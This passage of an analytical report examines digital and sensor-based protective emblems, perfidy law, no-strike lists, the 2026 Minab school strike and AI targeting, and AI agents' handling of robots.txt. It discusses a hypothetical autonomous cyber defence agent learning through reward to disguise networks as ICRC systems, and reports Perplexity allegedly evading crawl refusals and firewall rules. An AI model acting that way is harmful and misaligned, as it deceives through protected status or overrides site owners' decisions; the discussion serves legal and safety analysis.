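| Forged signal | Whether a recognised key produced it | A way to learn of stolen keys |
| Genuine signal on the wrong thing | Whether the name or address matches | Evidence that the name leads to the right machine |
| Genuine signal on something that has lost its protection | Nothing about current use | Evidence of what people are doing there now |

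### What a recipient can know about the source

When a crawler fetches robots.txt over an encrypted connection, its operator can be confident that the file came from the domain's server but cannot tell who wrote it. The author might be the owner of the content, the platform that hosts it or an intruder who has taken over the server. Site owners have a similar problem, since a crawler can give a false name.

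An armed force that receives a notification usually knows which office sent it, but has to trust the sender about everything else. It has more reason to do so when MSF reports a hospital it runs than when OCHA forwards a list of places it has not checked. The force can compare the coordinates with its own surveillance, but this may show only that a building is there, not what happens inside.

An emblem with endorsements also lets the recipient see which organisation controls the marked domain, which authority vouches for that organisation and what limits the authority set. However, the endorsement is still only a promise. *Digitalizing the Red Cross, Red Crescent and Red Crystal Emblems*, the ICRC's 2022 report on the project, explains that no single authority polices the emblems worldwide. Each state regulates their use and suppresses misuse under its own law. In a war between two states,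 each therefore depends partly on its enemy to prevent misuse on the enemy's side.

### Oblivious Digital Tokens

*Oblivious Digital Tokens* (Liskij, Ding and colleagues, 2025) presents an emblem designed for adversaries, on the assumption that both sides will exploit it as far as they can. The administrator runs a protected device alongside unprotected ones, and would like attackers to mistake the unprotected ones for hospital equipment. The administrator would also like to know when someone checks an emblem. The attacker wants to obey the law, but would also use the check to learn more about the target. Both must trust a neutral organisation, such as the ICRC, to issue the emblem.

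They argue that earlier designs trust the administrator too far. One of these puts the mark in a file name or an address, and the other is ADEM. An administrator who controls the operating system can watch who reads a marked file. One who controls the network can make an unprotected machine appear under a protected machine's identity. The criticism is fair, but it doesn't contradict the earlier proofs about ADEM, which concern forged and disowned signatures. David Basin worked on both designs. The new one ties the emblem to the hardware of a particular device and aims for three properties:

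| Property | What it requires | Who might try to break it |
|---|---|---|
| Binding integrity | Nobody can make an unprotected device pass as a protected one | The administrator |
| Verification obliviousness | Nobody, including the issuer, can tell that a check took place | The administrator |
| Security preservation | A check reveals no other private information about the device | The attacker |

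The neutral organisation installs a small program in a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that the device's other software cannot read or alter. Whenever the device opens a connection using TLS, the protocol that secures ordinary websites, the program adds a newly generated token. It does this whoever is at the other end, so sending a token does not reveal that anyone is checking.

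The attacker must already have a program on the device. When that program opens a connection, the protected hardware samples the program's memory and turns the sample into a code. The attacker separately works out what the code should be. If the two codes match, the program and the protected hardware are on the same device. An administrator could fake a match only by copying the right pieces of memory across before the hardware read them, and Liskij and colleagues argue that the hardware would either read the memory first or record the interruption.

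The two sides compare codes without revealing them. Call the device's code w and the attacker's expected code w′. The calculation uses a public number-like element g, which is easy to raise to a power but practically impossible to work back from. The device sends a random element u. The attacker picks a secret number s and replies with

v = gˢ · u^(w′)

The device picks its own secret number t and sends back y = gᵗ and z = vᵗ · u^(−wt). Substituting v gives

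z = g^(st) · u^((w′ − w)t)

If the codes are equal, the last factor is 1 and z equals yˢ, which the attacker can calculate. If they differ, that factor remains and hides w, so the attacker learns only that one guess was wrong. The attacker can't guess again until the device opens another connection. In one deliberately unfavourable case, Liskij and colleagues put the chance of learning a quarter of a secret key after a million guesses at 2⁻⁵⁹, or about one in 580 quadrillion.

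They proved binding integrity with Tamarin, a program for analysing security protocols, and the other two properties by hand. They also built a prototype on a laptop and averaged its timings over 1,000 runs. Setting up a connection normally took about 20 milliseconds, and the token added about 144. A program that opened 20 connections one after another would lose nearly three seconds. The delay occurs every time the device connects, even if nobody ever checks. The attacker's server took less than a millisecond longer than usual to respond.

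The most troubling assumption is that the attacker's program is already on the device, undetected. An attacker would have to break into a hospital's computer to learn that it belongs to one, and the intrusion could disrupt fragile equipment. Liskij and colleagues reply that states already work this way when they scout targets. They suggest that attackers without such access use ADEM for a preliminary check, and that organisations could deploy both designs together. Using both seems wise, since a hospital is better off if attackers recognise it before they break in.

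The hardware is another obstacle. The design does not work on cloud virtual machines or on devices without a trusted execution environment, which probably rules out much hospital equipment. The prototype uses an Intel technology that the company is dropping from future personal computers, though not from servers. Researchers have extracted secrets from such hardware before, and a stolen key would let an administrator copy the token to other machines. The prototype also broke connections to servers running OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, because OpenSSL no longer supports the type of message that carries the token.

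A token that passes the check proves that the neutral organisation protected the device, but a failed check does not prove that the device is unprotected, because someone may have tampered with the token in transit. The token also does not show how people are using the device, and Liskij and colleagues leave attacks launched from protected devices outside their analysis. Their design therefore handles faulty binding well but does not address lost protection.

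### Perfidy and misuse of the emblem

Perfidy is one of two separate IHL prohibitions on abusing protected status. Additional Protocol I defines it as killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by inviting them to believe that the law protects someone or something, intending to betray that belief. A soldier who pretends to surrender and then shoots commits perfidy. Other deception, such as camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation, is lawful under the treaty (text reproduced in Price, 2020).

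The definition is narrow. Cyber Law Toolkit's *Scenario 15*, a legal analysis of imagined cyber operations, says that destroying property by such a trick is not perfidy under this rule. States also disagree about whether capturing an enemy by perfidy is prohibited. The ICRC considers it prohibited under customary law, which binds states regardless of which treaties they have joined, but the United States does not.

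The ban on improper use of the emblem is much wider. It covers any use the law does not intend, whether or not the use hurts or deceives anyone. Soldiers who paint a red cross on an ammunition lorry break this rule even if they never drive the lorry.

Cyber Law Toolkit applies both rules to four operations during a war between two states:

| Imagined operation | Perfidy? | Improper use of an emblem? |
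|---|---|---|
| A state builds fake military networks to waste enemy hackers' time | No, a lawful ruse | No |
| Hackers posing as a medical provider kill a commander through an insulin pump | Disputed, because they deceived only a machine | No |
| Hackers take over a Red Cross app and announce an aid delivery, and the crowd blocks enemy reinforcements | No, because they deceived civilians, not the enemy | Arguably yes |
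| Hackers swap the two armies' markers on the enemy's tracking system | No, because IHL does not protect soldiers from their own side's fire | Disputed, because the rule on enemy insignia may cover only physical objects |

The insulin pump case divides lawyers because the treaty refers to an adversary's "confidence". Some experts behind the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, thought that gaining the confidence of a computer system was enough, while others thought a human had to be involved. Price agrees with the second group and argues that confidence means human trust.

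In *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (Articles of War, 2026), the legal scholars White, Kwik and Velenczei argue for the broader reading. They imagine a convoy of unmanned vehicles that sends medical signals and matches an entry in a protected registry. One AI system classifies the convoy as medical, and another withholds fire. The convoy then releases armed drones, which kill people. They concede that a machine cannot believe anything, but the system held fire because of a claim to legal protection, and they think the law should treat that as reliance.

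Their best argument is that if the law allowed a dishonest enemy to exploit machines that respect medical signals, armed forces would have a reason to build machines that ignored them. The more reliably machines respect the signals, the easier this exploitation becomes. Price's reading fits the treaty's wording more naturally, since the text is about leading an adversary "to believe". But the two readings may differ little in practice. If an officer holds fire because an AI system has reported a fake medical convoy as real, the officer has been deceived too.

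How the emblem ban applies online is also uncertain, because states wrote it for painted signs and flags. The Toolkit considers it less clear whether the ban covers online messages that falsely appear to come from the ICRC. In the app case, it finds a probable violation partly because the app's name contains the words "Red Cross", which the First Geneva Convention expressly protects. Lawyers are less sure about domain names, network addresses and the technical data that accompanies internet traffic. Adding the digital emblem to IHL would settle whether the ban covers a forged one, but perhaps not whether it covers an imitation of a hospital's website.

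Treacherous killing is also a war crime under the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court. In December 2025 the court's prosecutors published a policy affirming that the statute applies fully to conduct in cyberspace, according to the American Society of International Law. An earlier draft, the ICC Office of the Prosecutor's *Policy on Cyber Enabled Crimes* (2025), gives examples of war crimes that people could commit by computer. The examples include neither perfidy nor misuse of the emblem, though the draft says that readers should not infer anything from an omission.

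### Could a defensive AI learn to imitate a hospital?

Until recently, an emblem could be misused only if a person had at least tacitly approved it. Jonathan Kwik, an international law researcher, and Adriaan Wiese, who runs a defence technology company, argue in Articles of War's *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* (2025) that autonomous cyber defence agents may change this. These AI systems detect attacks on a network and choose how to respond. Armed forces want such agents because they have too few human defenders. Frazer-Nash's *ARCD newsletter* (2025) describes a British government programme that aspires to "Full Auto" cyber defence for military platforms, although the concepts the newsletter calls ready for use are meant to support human defenders.

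Kwik and Wiese start with reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to raise a score. Suppose an agent's score rises when fewer attacks succeed. The agent may find in past data that attackers hit ICRC systems less often than others, or read online that the emblem protects whoever bears it. Many agents can already set up decoys that make a network look like something else. If the enemy obeys the law and avoids anything that appears to belong to the ICRC, imitating the ICRC raises the score. The agent could adopt this tactic even if none of its designers had thought of it.

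Kwik and Wiese report no experiment or real case in which an agent did this. They rely on the general behaviour of reinforcement learning and on abilities that cyber defence agents already have. *Can AI independently decide to commit wartime treachery?* (2025), a summary from the Asser Institute, where Kwik works, presents the scenario as a logical outcome of how current AI learns. It also stresses that an agent might act so quickly that it adopts the disguise before its operator notices.

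The scenario is plausible, but it depends on two conditions that get little attention in the argument. The agent needs permission, or at least the technical means, to present its network as an outside organisation. It also needs some way to learn that the disguise works. If engineers train it in a simulation where attackers ignore emblems, imitating one brings no reward, and the agent would have to get the idea from elsewhere, such as text it has read. Researchers could test the claim by giving simulated attackers a rule to spare marked systems and observing what the defending agent does. Until someone publishes such a result, the behaviour remains a hypothetical risk, though still one to design against.

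The legal answer is clearer than the technical one. Kwik and Wiese conclude that, because the ban on misusing protective emblems is absolute, an armed force would probably breach it even if its operators neither intended nor foresaw the disguise. Perfidy is less likely to apply, since it requires both an intention to deceive and harm to a person. Disguising a network as an ordinary civilian one seems lawful if the purpose is purely defensive.

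White, Kwik and Velenczei warn that a state might plan a deception and then claim it was an accident, blaming its AI system's learning. To test that claim, investigators would probably need access to the system and to its designers' earlier decisions.

Kwik and Wiese propose safeguards for both sides. Developers could add supervised learning, in which people show the agent acceptable responses, to put certain names, signs and addresses off limits. Kwik and Wiese admit that this is hard when an agent can take a vast range of actions. A fixed block on known protected names would be simpler, but it would miss any unlisted hospital.

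Their other safeguard is for protected organisations to adopt signed emblems such as ADEM, which they consider an agent extremely unlikely to fake. This should hold as long as the signing keys are safe. But an agent could still imitate the unsigned parts of a hospital's online presence. Signed emblems would stop that from working only if attackers ignored all unsigned evidence, and attackers who did so would fail to recognise many real hospitals.

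### Accepting a false claim and rejecting a true one

A recipient checking an emblem can mistakenly accept a false claim and spare a military target, or reject a true one and attack a hospital. Stricter checking usually makes the first mistake less common but the second more common.

Suppose a cyber unit examines 1,000 military systems and 20 hospital systems. It could accept every emblem with a correct signature, or only those endorsed by an authority it already trusts. In the invented figures below, some hospital systems have no emblem, others have an emblem but no endorsement the unit trusts, and a few military systems carry false emblems.

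| | Any correctly signed emblem | Only emblems with a trusted endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital systems recognised | 18 | 12 |
| Hospital systems missed | 2 | 8 |
| Military systems spared by mistake | 10 | 1 |

Under the looser rule, only 18 of the 28 accepted emblems (64%) mark real hospitals. Just 1% of the military systems are cheating, but military systems far outnumber hospitals. The stricter rule raises the share to 12 out of 13 (92%), and a commander might prefer it. But it also exposes six more hospitals, unless the unit investigates further when a check fails.

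How sure the unit should be before it attacks depends on how much worse it is to attack a hospital by mistake than to spare a military system by mistake. If it is k times as bad, the unit should hold back whenever the chance that the system belongs to a hospital exceeds 1/(k + 1). With k at 99, any chance above 1% is enough. IHL sets no such threshold, but under Additional Protocol I, attackers who are unsure whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. If they are unsure whether an object normally used for civilian purposes, such as a home or school, is serving the enemy's military effort, they must presume that it is not.

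One reason for this presumption is that wrongly attacking is harder to undo than wrongly holding back. A unit that spares a military server can usually keep watching and attack it later, but if it disables a hospital's server and the ventilators fail, nobody can bring back the patients who die. The attacker is also better able to resolve the doubt, because it chooses when to strike and can look for more evidence, while the people in the hospital may not know that anyone suspects them. And if doubt counted against civilians, one side's misuse of a few emblems would give the other an excuse to ignore all of them.

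The presumption can endanger soldiers, since those who give the imagined convoy the benefit of the doubt may die if its medical signals are false. IHL does not require them to ignore evidence such as incoming fire, and they can keep their distance or look more closely while they decide. But the enemy's trickery does not release them from their obligations. *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, an article on countermeasures against military AI, argues that lawful deception likewise does not reduce an attacker's duty to distinguish civilians from fighters and take precautions.

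Under the presumption, software cannot treat a failed emblem check as proof that a site is a military target. The check may have failed only because a hospital let a certificate expire. Even solid evidence of misuse does not remove the duty to warn before attacking.

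## Making military AI systems take account of protected status

Targeting software can take account of a hospital only if someone has recorded the hospital in data the software reads. In an air campaign, that record is usually the no-strike list. The Joint Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction from the staff of America's most senior military officer, explains how American commands build and use these lists. Some details may have changed since, but the central database was still in use in 2026.

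### Making and checking a no-strike list

Staff draft the American list from the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which holds a record for each known site, with a five-digit code for the site's function. A hospital is 43410, a clinic 43420, and a primary or secondary school 49610. Staff retrieve all of a country's records that have a protected code. The regional command then adds and corrects entries, preferably under a single coordinator, and its commander approves the result.

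Anyone with relevant information can nominate a site, and the instruction provides for nominations by fax, phone and email. A full nomination includes the site's name, its coordinates, the outline of its perimeter, and how many people work there and when. The outline lets software protect the whole site rather than a single point. Coordinates for protected sites must be as accurate as those for targets. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supervises the records, checks them for duplicates, wrong codes and similar errors. A command may list an endangered site before anyone has verified it, which makes sense because a mistaken entry can be corrected later.

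Commands can display the finished no-strike list as a layer on the digital maps they use to direct attacks. Whenever the no-strike list or the target list changes, they must compare the two for conflicts. They must also check each target against the latest no-strike list before attacking it.

People then have to answer five questions:

- Have they positively identified the target?
- Are there protected people or objects within range of the weapon's effects?
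- Could a different weapon or method spare them?
- How many civilians would the attack probably kill or injure?
- Would that harm be excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and does a higher commander need to decide?

Software is well suited to checking for protected sites near a target, because it can draw a circle around the aim point and find the outlines of listed sites inside it. It is less reliable at establishing whether the target itself is protected, because a database record shows only what someone thought the building was when they made the entry, which may be wrong or out of date.

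### What an old record protects

Buildings change use, and an old record can then protect the wrong one or mark a civilian building as a target.

| What happened | Effect of the old record |
|---|---|
| A clinic moved across town | The empty building stays protected and the new clinic has no entry |
| Soldiers turned a school into a barracks | The barracks stays on the no-strike list |
| A military building became a school | The school still has a military code, so the search for protected sites misses it |

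These errors build up. Suppose 2% of buildings change function each year and none changes back. After seven years without a review, about 13% of records (1 − 0.98⁷) would have the wrong code, or about 1,300 in a database of 10,000 buildings.

Comparing the no-strike list with the target list would not reveal the mistake in the table's last row. If the school's only record has a military code, the school can appear on the target list and not on the no-strike list, so the comparison would find no conflict even though both lists are wrong.

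Under the American instruction, images used to estimate harm to civilians near a target should be no more than 90 days old, or 180 if a commander grants a waiver and intelligence shows no sign of change. But according to a footnote, this limit does not set a standard for refreshing the database.

The instruction is also more detailed about sites that lose protection than about sites that gain it. The command must record the date and reason for removing a site from the list, and normally only the regional commander or a designated representative can approve the removal. The main exceptions are urgent strikes on sites confirmed by intelligence to be in military use, and cases where troops are under fire. A former military building that is now a school has to be added through the ordinary process, which depends on someone noticing the change and reporting it to the right database.

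### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The attack killed 156 civilians, including 120 children, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that UN-appointed investigators counted 157 dead, including 123 children. Earlier counts were higher. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) put the toll at 175 or more in March, and Iranian state media reported 182.

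The school's building had once belonged to a neighbouring base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Between 2013 and 2016 it was fenced off from the base, its watchtowers were removed and three public entrances were opened, according to Just Security. The school had blue and pink walls and a sports field painted on the asphalt, and it had been online for years.

People briefed on the preliminary inquiry told The New York Times that the DIA's records still labelled the school building a military target (*US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*, 2026). Officers at CENTCOM, which ran the American campaign, used the outdated data to produce the strike's coordinates, according to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026).

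An American analyst had noticed the change of use in 2019 and noted it in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that the note never reached commanders. American personnel reviewed the building several times without updating its record. Press accounts also mention ignored warnings, but this note seems to have been lost rather than ignored.

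The age of the images may explain less than it seems to. The New York Times reported that they were seven years old, so from about 2019. But commercial satellite pictures from 2018 already showed bright walls and a football pitch, according to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American press reports. If both dates are right, a careful look at the old images could have revealed the school. Newer pictures would have helped only if someone had used them to check whether the building was still military.

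The Trump administration had also closed a Pentagon programme designed to prompt such questions. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the programme ran from 2022 to 2025 and called for deeper planning before attacks, including real-time mapping of where civilians were. Current and former officials told Allam that its policies would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed in the year after it closed. They were speaking about American operations in general, and nobody can know whether the programme would have caught this error.

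By 26 November 2026 the Pentagon had not published its findings. CENTCOM received the results of an independent investigation in April, according to Egypt Independent. An official said the delay was because further examination was needed, as the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. In May, CENTCOM's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said the inquiry was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). In September American media reported that Pentagon investigators blamed flawed intelligence, outdated images and over-reliance on AI.

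That month the UN investigators published their own conclusion that there were reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. They had written to Washington three times and received no reply.

### What AI did in the Minab strike

American forces used the Maven Smart System, a platform from the software company Palantir that combines intelligence from many sources. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the system identified top-priority targets and helped choose weapons for them. The Decoder reports that the system included Anthropic's Claude model and suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day.

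Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). But in March, sources had told Semafor that people were to blame, not AI, and Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* calls the early speculation about AI wrong. Both reports could be true. The software may have recommended the site because of a wrong record that people had failed to correct, and an officer may then have approved it.

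According to *AI at war in Iran* (Harding, 2026), Cooper said in March that a human always makes the final decision about what to strike. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led CENTCOM, said in October that he believed a human had made that decision at Minab. Neither remark shows how closely the person making the decision examined the evidence.

Some CENTCOM staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, according to 凤凰网. Palantir's spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in it. That may be correct about Palantir's obligations, but if staff relied on the software to catch old data and Palantir had never agreed to do that, the error could get through because nobody was checking for it.

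The public still does not know whether Maven singled out the school or passed on a target already in the database, what the officers saw on their screens, or how long they spent on the decision. The Decoder reports that it is also unclear whether CENTCOM requested target vetting, an optional check of the underlying intelligence. Agencies such as the DIA and the CIA examine a target's electronic folder during vetting, according to Popular Science's *The Pentagon won’t say why its targeting manual was released online*. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

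Speed is an obvious possible explanation, but it fits an attack on a building less well than an attack on a vehicle spotted an hour earlier. American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review what the systems give them. But this building had been in the same place for years, and CENTCOM had reviewed its targets before the war.

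### Comparing targets with other evidence

Some targeting experts hope that more AI will catch such errors. Software would search for evidence that each planned target's record is wrong, such as a notice from an aid agency, a school's website or a playground in a recent image. It would send any discrepancy to an analyst. The Decoder mentions a simple version that checks targets against public services such as Google Maps.

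Such a search could have found plenty of evidence about the Minab school, but one case chosen after the error came to light does not show how often the method works. Suppose a command has 1,000 planned targets, and five are now civilian buildings. If the software flags four of the five and also 5% of the genuine targets, analysts receive about 54 alerts, of which four are correct. Checking them at 20 minutes each takes 18 hours, which seems little work for saving four civilian buildings. But analysts who find nothing wrong in 50 of the 54 may start dismissing alerts too quickly. The fifth building gets no alert, and officers may trust its record more because it has passed the check.

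The comparison also has to use independent evidence, because a program that checks only the MIDB will repeat its mistakes. Public maps also contain errors, and an enemy could label a barracks as a school, so an alert should lead to an investigation rather than automatically cancel the strike. Commands would also need their own copy of the map data, because sending an outside company a list of planned targets would reveal the operation.

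The same method could work for notified convoys. If an aid agency has filed a route and timetable, software could compare them with the movements of the vehicles a drone is following and show the operator any match. This might have helped the World Central Kitchen convoy in Gaza, but only if its notice had reached the software.

Connecting the data may be harder than building the AI. According to The Decoder, at least two American intelligence databases have never been linked to the official target database. The MIDB dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. The Pentagon announced an initiative on AI agents after the Los Angeles Times report, but an agent cannot compare a target with a note it cannot access.

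Larry Lewis, who wrote the CNA paper on humanitarian notification, told O'Connor that armed forces rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, "so they don't get them". He thinks the most important step is checking the results after operations that use AI. Otherwise, a command cannot tell whether its tools are helping. This is also good advice for target checks, where a command could record each alert, the analyst's decision and what the building turned out to be.

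### Weapons that refuse a marked target

A list can be wrong by the time the weapon arrives, so another proposal puts a last check in the weapon itself. Jason Scholz and Jai Galliott, two researchers in Australia, call it "minimally just AI". A person still chooses the target, and the software's only moral task is to recognise certain things the weapon must not attack, such as a red cross. Scholz and Galliott contrast this with a "maximally just" machine, which would have to make every ethical judgement about an attack.

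In a simple version, a camera on the approaching weapon searches the area around the aim point for protective signs. If the software recognises one with enough confidence, the weapon turns away or disarms itself.

The weapon has little time to recognise a protective sign. A sign 3 metres wide, seen from 2 kilometres away, spans 1.5 milliradians. If each pixel of the camera covers 0.25 milliradians, the sign is six pixels wide. At 1 kilometre it is 12 pixels wide and much easier to recognise, but a missile travelling at 250 metres a second is then only four seconds from impact. A convincing test would therefore measure how often the software recognises signs at different distances and angles, including in smoke and darkness, and how often it detects a sign where there is none.

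The most common objection is that an enemy would paint red crosses on its weapons depots. IHL already forbids this, and it already works on pilots who respect the emblem. But a pilot can notice rockets being fired from a marked building, which a program that looks only for the emblem would miss. Designers could let an operator override the program's refusal to strike, though an operator who is convinced that the target is military might override a correct refusal too. Requiring a second person to approve the override would reduce that risk but add a delay, and there may not be time for it once a missile is in flight.

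A weapon that turns away has to come down somewhere, so planners need to choose a safe place in advance. Cameras, processors and testing add to the cost of each weapon, and older weapons may have no suitable sensor.

False confidence is the most serious problem. Most protected people and places display no emblem, and IHL provides none for ordinary schools. Software that searched only for red crosses would not have stopped a missile at Minab. Training the software to recognise playgrounds and hospital entrances would protect more places, but these features are less standardised than a red cross, so more mistakes are likely. An armed force that relies on the check may also put less effort into verifying targets before launch, when the person choosing the target has better evidence and more time than the software does.

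### An emblem for heat and radar sensors

A refusal system can act only on signs its sensors detect, and the drone crews following World Central Kitchen's cars could not see the logos on the roofs at night. A cross-frequency emblem would show the same protective sign in ordinary light, in infrared and on radar. The revised Annex I to Additional Protocol I would permit this, since it allows emblems made of materials that technical instruments can recognise.

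A heat camera detects infrared radiation, and materials at the same temperature emit different amounts of it depending on their emissivity. A cross made from a material with a lower emissivity than the roof would normally look colder than the roof around it, even without power.

The contrast also depends on the sky, because a surface that emits less reflects more. If the roof and the cross are both at temperature T and the sky radiates as if it were at temperature S, the difference in radiation is approximately

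Δε × σ × (T⁴ − S⁴)

where Δε is the difference in emissivity and σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. Take a roof at 300 kelvin (27°C) and a difference in emissivity of 0.15. Under a clear night sky at 260 kelvin, the contrast is about 30 watts per square metre. Under low cloud at 295 kelvin it falls to 4.5, a drop of 85%. A heated emblem would be more reliable in cloudy weather but would need power.

Markings meant for radar need a different material. Three metal plates at right angles, like the inside corner of a box, reflect radar back towards its source. Several of these in an agreed pattern could produce a recognisable mark, provided the radar can distinguish one from the next.

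An emblem of this kind needs no network connection, and it stays with the vehicle it marks, so a convoy can change its route without sending new coordinates. But anyone who obtains the materials can copy it, because a pattern of hot and cold patches carries no digital signature. It would also make a clinic visible at night to attackers who want to hit clinics, so staff need to be able to cover it or switch it off.

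Hospitals and aid agencies would be the first to pay, since they would have to buy and maintain the markings, and they would gain little until armed forces trained people or software to recognise them. As with the painted emblem, the lack of a mark must not count as evidence that a building is a target. A crew with a good heat camera might easily forget this if most of the hospitals it had seen stood out clearly.

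### Checking an emblem during an automated cyber operation

Under the Joint Staff instruction, a command may also put a computer network on a no-strike list if it serves a hospital or another protected function. The network is identified by its internet address and, if possible, the location of its machines. In 2015 staff had to enter these networks by hand, and the American military had no joint method for estimating the wider damage from a cyber operation. According to the instruction, physical distance may matter less than the number of links between two systems, so a hospital on another continent may be at greater risk than an office next door to the target.

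The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* on AI in the military domain list cyber operations among the military uses of AI and state that international humanitarian law applies to AI in warfare. The ICRC added a separate set of answers on AI and cyber operations in October 2026 (ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* (2026)).

Additional Protocol I gives the duty to verify a target to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which means people. Software can gather evidence for them and stop an operation, but it cannot take over their legal responsibility. The duty is hard to apply to malware that spreads by itself, because nobody is present when it reaches each machine. The people who release it have to decide beforehand what it may damage and what it must check.

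If hospitals adopted ADEM emblems, an automated tool could check for them as follows:

1. Before the operation, the cyber unit gives the tool the public keys it trusts and a recent list of revoked certificates.
2. When the tool reaches a machine, it identifies the machine's name or address and requests any emblem.
3. It checks the signatures and expiry date, and whether the emblem covers that machine.
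4. If the emblem is valid, the tool leaves the machine alone and reports it to the unit.
5. If there is no emblem or the check fails, the tool does nothing harmful unless other evidence shows that the machine is a lawful target.
6. Immediately before any harmful action, it checks again, because the hospital may have published an emblem in the meantime.

The second step should not reveal the operation. Rodenhäuser and Vignati write that the emblem should ideally be among the information any intruder requests from a system. The tool would then receive the emblem during its normal work.

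Digital Watch's *Promoting the Digital Emblem* reports that audience members at a 2023 forum on the emblem doubted that fast, AI-assisted cyber tools would take time to verify it. Verification need not cause a long delay. If each check took a fifth of a second, a tool would need about 33 minutes to check 10,000 machines one after another, or 20 seconds to check them 100 at a time. Most operations could tolerate a 20-second delay, so the stronger reason for doubt is that the people who build the tools may choose to leave the check out.

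The fifth step is harder to automate. A tool may find hospital software on an unmarked machine, or a network that a hospital shares with an army. It could send such cases to a human, but only if it can communicate without exposing the operation. Otherwise it has to leave the machine alone, and its designers have to accept that it will miss some lawful targets.

### Consistency and context

When the rule is simple, a machine has some advantages over a soldier because it does not get tired or frightened and can check every target against the full list of protected sites. The gunship crew at Kunduz had no such list, and officers in Gaza attacked the World Central Kitchen cars despite an order against strikes around aid convoys. With the right data, software that required a check or a higher commander's approval before each launch could have made both mistakes less likely.

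A consistent machine also repeats its mistakes. Two soldiers may judge the same building differently, and one may notice the playground, but every copy of a program with the same wrong record will make the same error. Feldstein warns that small design flaws can have large effects when AI does most of the work of turning intelligence into targets.

Making more strikes can cancel out an improvement in accuracy. If people make 1,000 strikes with an error rate of 1%, they hit ten wrong targets. If software halves the error rate but allows 5,000 strikes in the same period, they hit 25. Supporters can truthfully say that each strike is safer, even though more civilians die.

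Many decisions also depend on facts that no sign conveys. A hospital with a red cross may have lost its protection because fighters are launching attacks from it. A soldier who was a lawful target a minute ago is protected once wounded and no longer fighting. The American instruction has commanders decide a site's main function from current intelligence, and they may have to weigh conflicting evidence.

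These difficulties matter less, and the case for using the software is much stronger, if it can only stop an attack. A program needs little understanding of context to hold fire when it detects a red cross, and a person can then investigate whether the hospital has lost its protection. A program that authorised attacks would also have to recognise every unmarked clinic and wounded soldier.

Even a program that can only block attacks has to be accurate enough for commanders to keep using it. If it stops many lawful attacks, they will want to switch it off, and the hospitals it would have recognised will lose its protection.

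## Making commercial AI agents look for signals and obey them

When someone asks a chatbot to find a plumber, it may open a dozen websites before it answers. Some may have a robots.txt file that disallows AI systems. AI companies disagree about whether the file applies to user-triggered fetches, which are page requests an AI product makes in response to a user's request.

### Crawler or browser?

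The robots.txt standard by Koster et al. applies to crawlers, which it describes as automated clients. It mentions browsers only as an example of a client that displays pages. An agent is automated like a crawler, but a person is waiting for its result.

The argument for treating an agent as a browser is that its user could have opened the same page without consulting robots.txt. Google says its user-triggered fetchers "generally ignore robots.txt rules" because a user requested the fetch. These fetchers include tools that read pages aloud, preview links in text messages and collect news feeds. Few website owners would object to most of them. If the read-aloud tool obeyed robots.txt, an owner who wanted to keep search engines out might also stop blind visitors from listening to a page.

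Site owners who see the agent as a crawler think about what the site gets in return. A human visitor sees the ads and may subscribe, while an agent takes the text and delivers the answer elsewhere. Often the user has only asked a question, and the software decides which sites to open and how many.

Who chose the page seems a better test of whether an agent is acting as a browser or a crawler than whether a person is waiting. Google's NotebookLM fetches addresses that users supply as sources, which is close to what a browser does. A chatbot that picks 20 pages to answer one question is closer to a crawler that starts work on request. *terms.txt* (Chowdhury, 2026) similarly distinguishes an agent that a service runs to support its answers from one that acts for a specific person. The second should inherit that person's rights, such as access through a newspaper subscription.

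The argument became public in August 2025, when Cloudflare's *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* accused the AI search company Perplexity of reaching sites that had refused it. Perplexity replied that its assistant was fetching pages to answer users' questions, not crawling. This reply addresses only part of the complaint. Cloudflare's customers had disallowed Perplexity in robots.txt and also set up firewall rules against both of its declared bots, and they reported that it still got through. It may be unclear how robots.txt applies to a fetch triggered by a user, but a firewall rule that names the fetcher leaves little doubt that the owner wants to keep it out.

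Website owners can't easily tell whether a visitor is an AI agent, because many agents now operate real browsers. *FP-Agent* (2026) tested seven browsing agents and found that Cloudflare's bot detection caught only one, although all seven typed, scrolled and moved the mouse differently from people.

### What the companies say they do

The four companies' stated policies differ most on user-triggered fetches:

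| Company | AI training | Search | User-triggered fetches |
|---|---|---|---|
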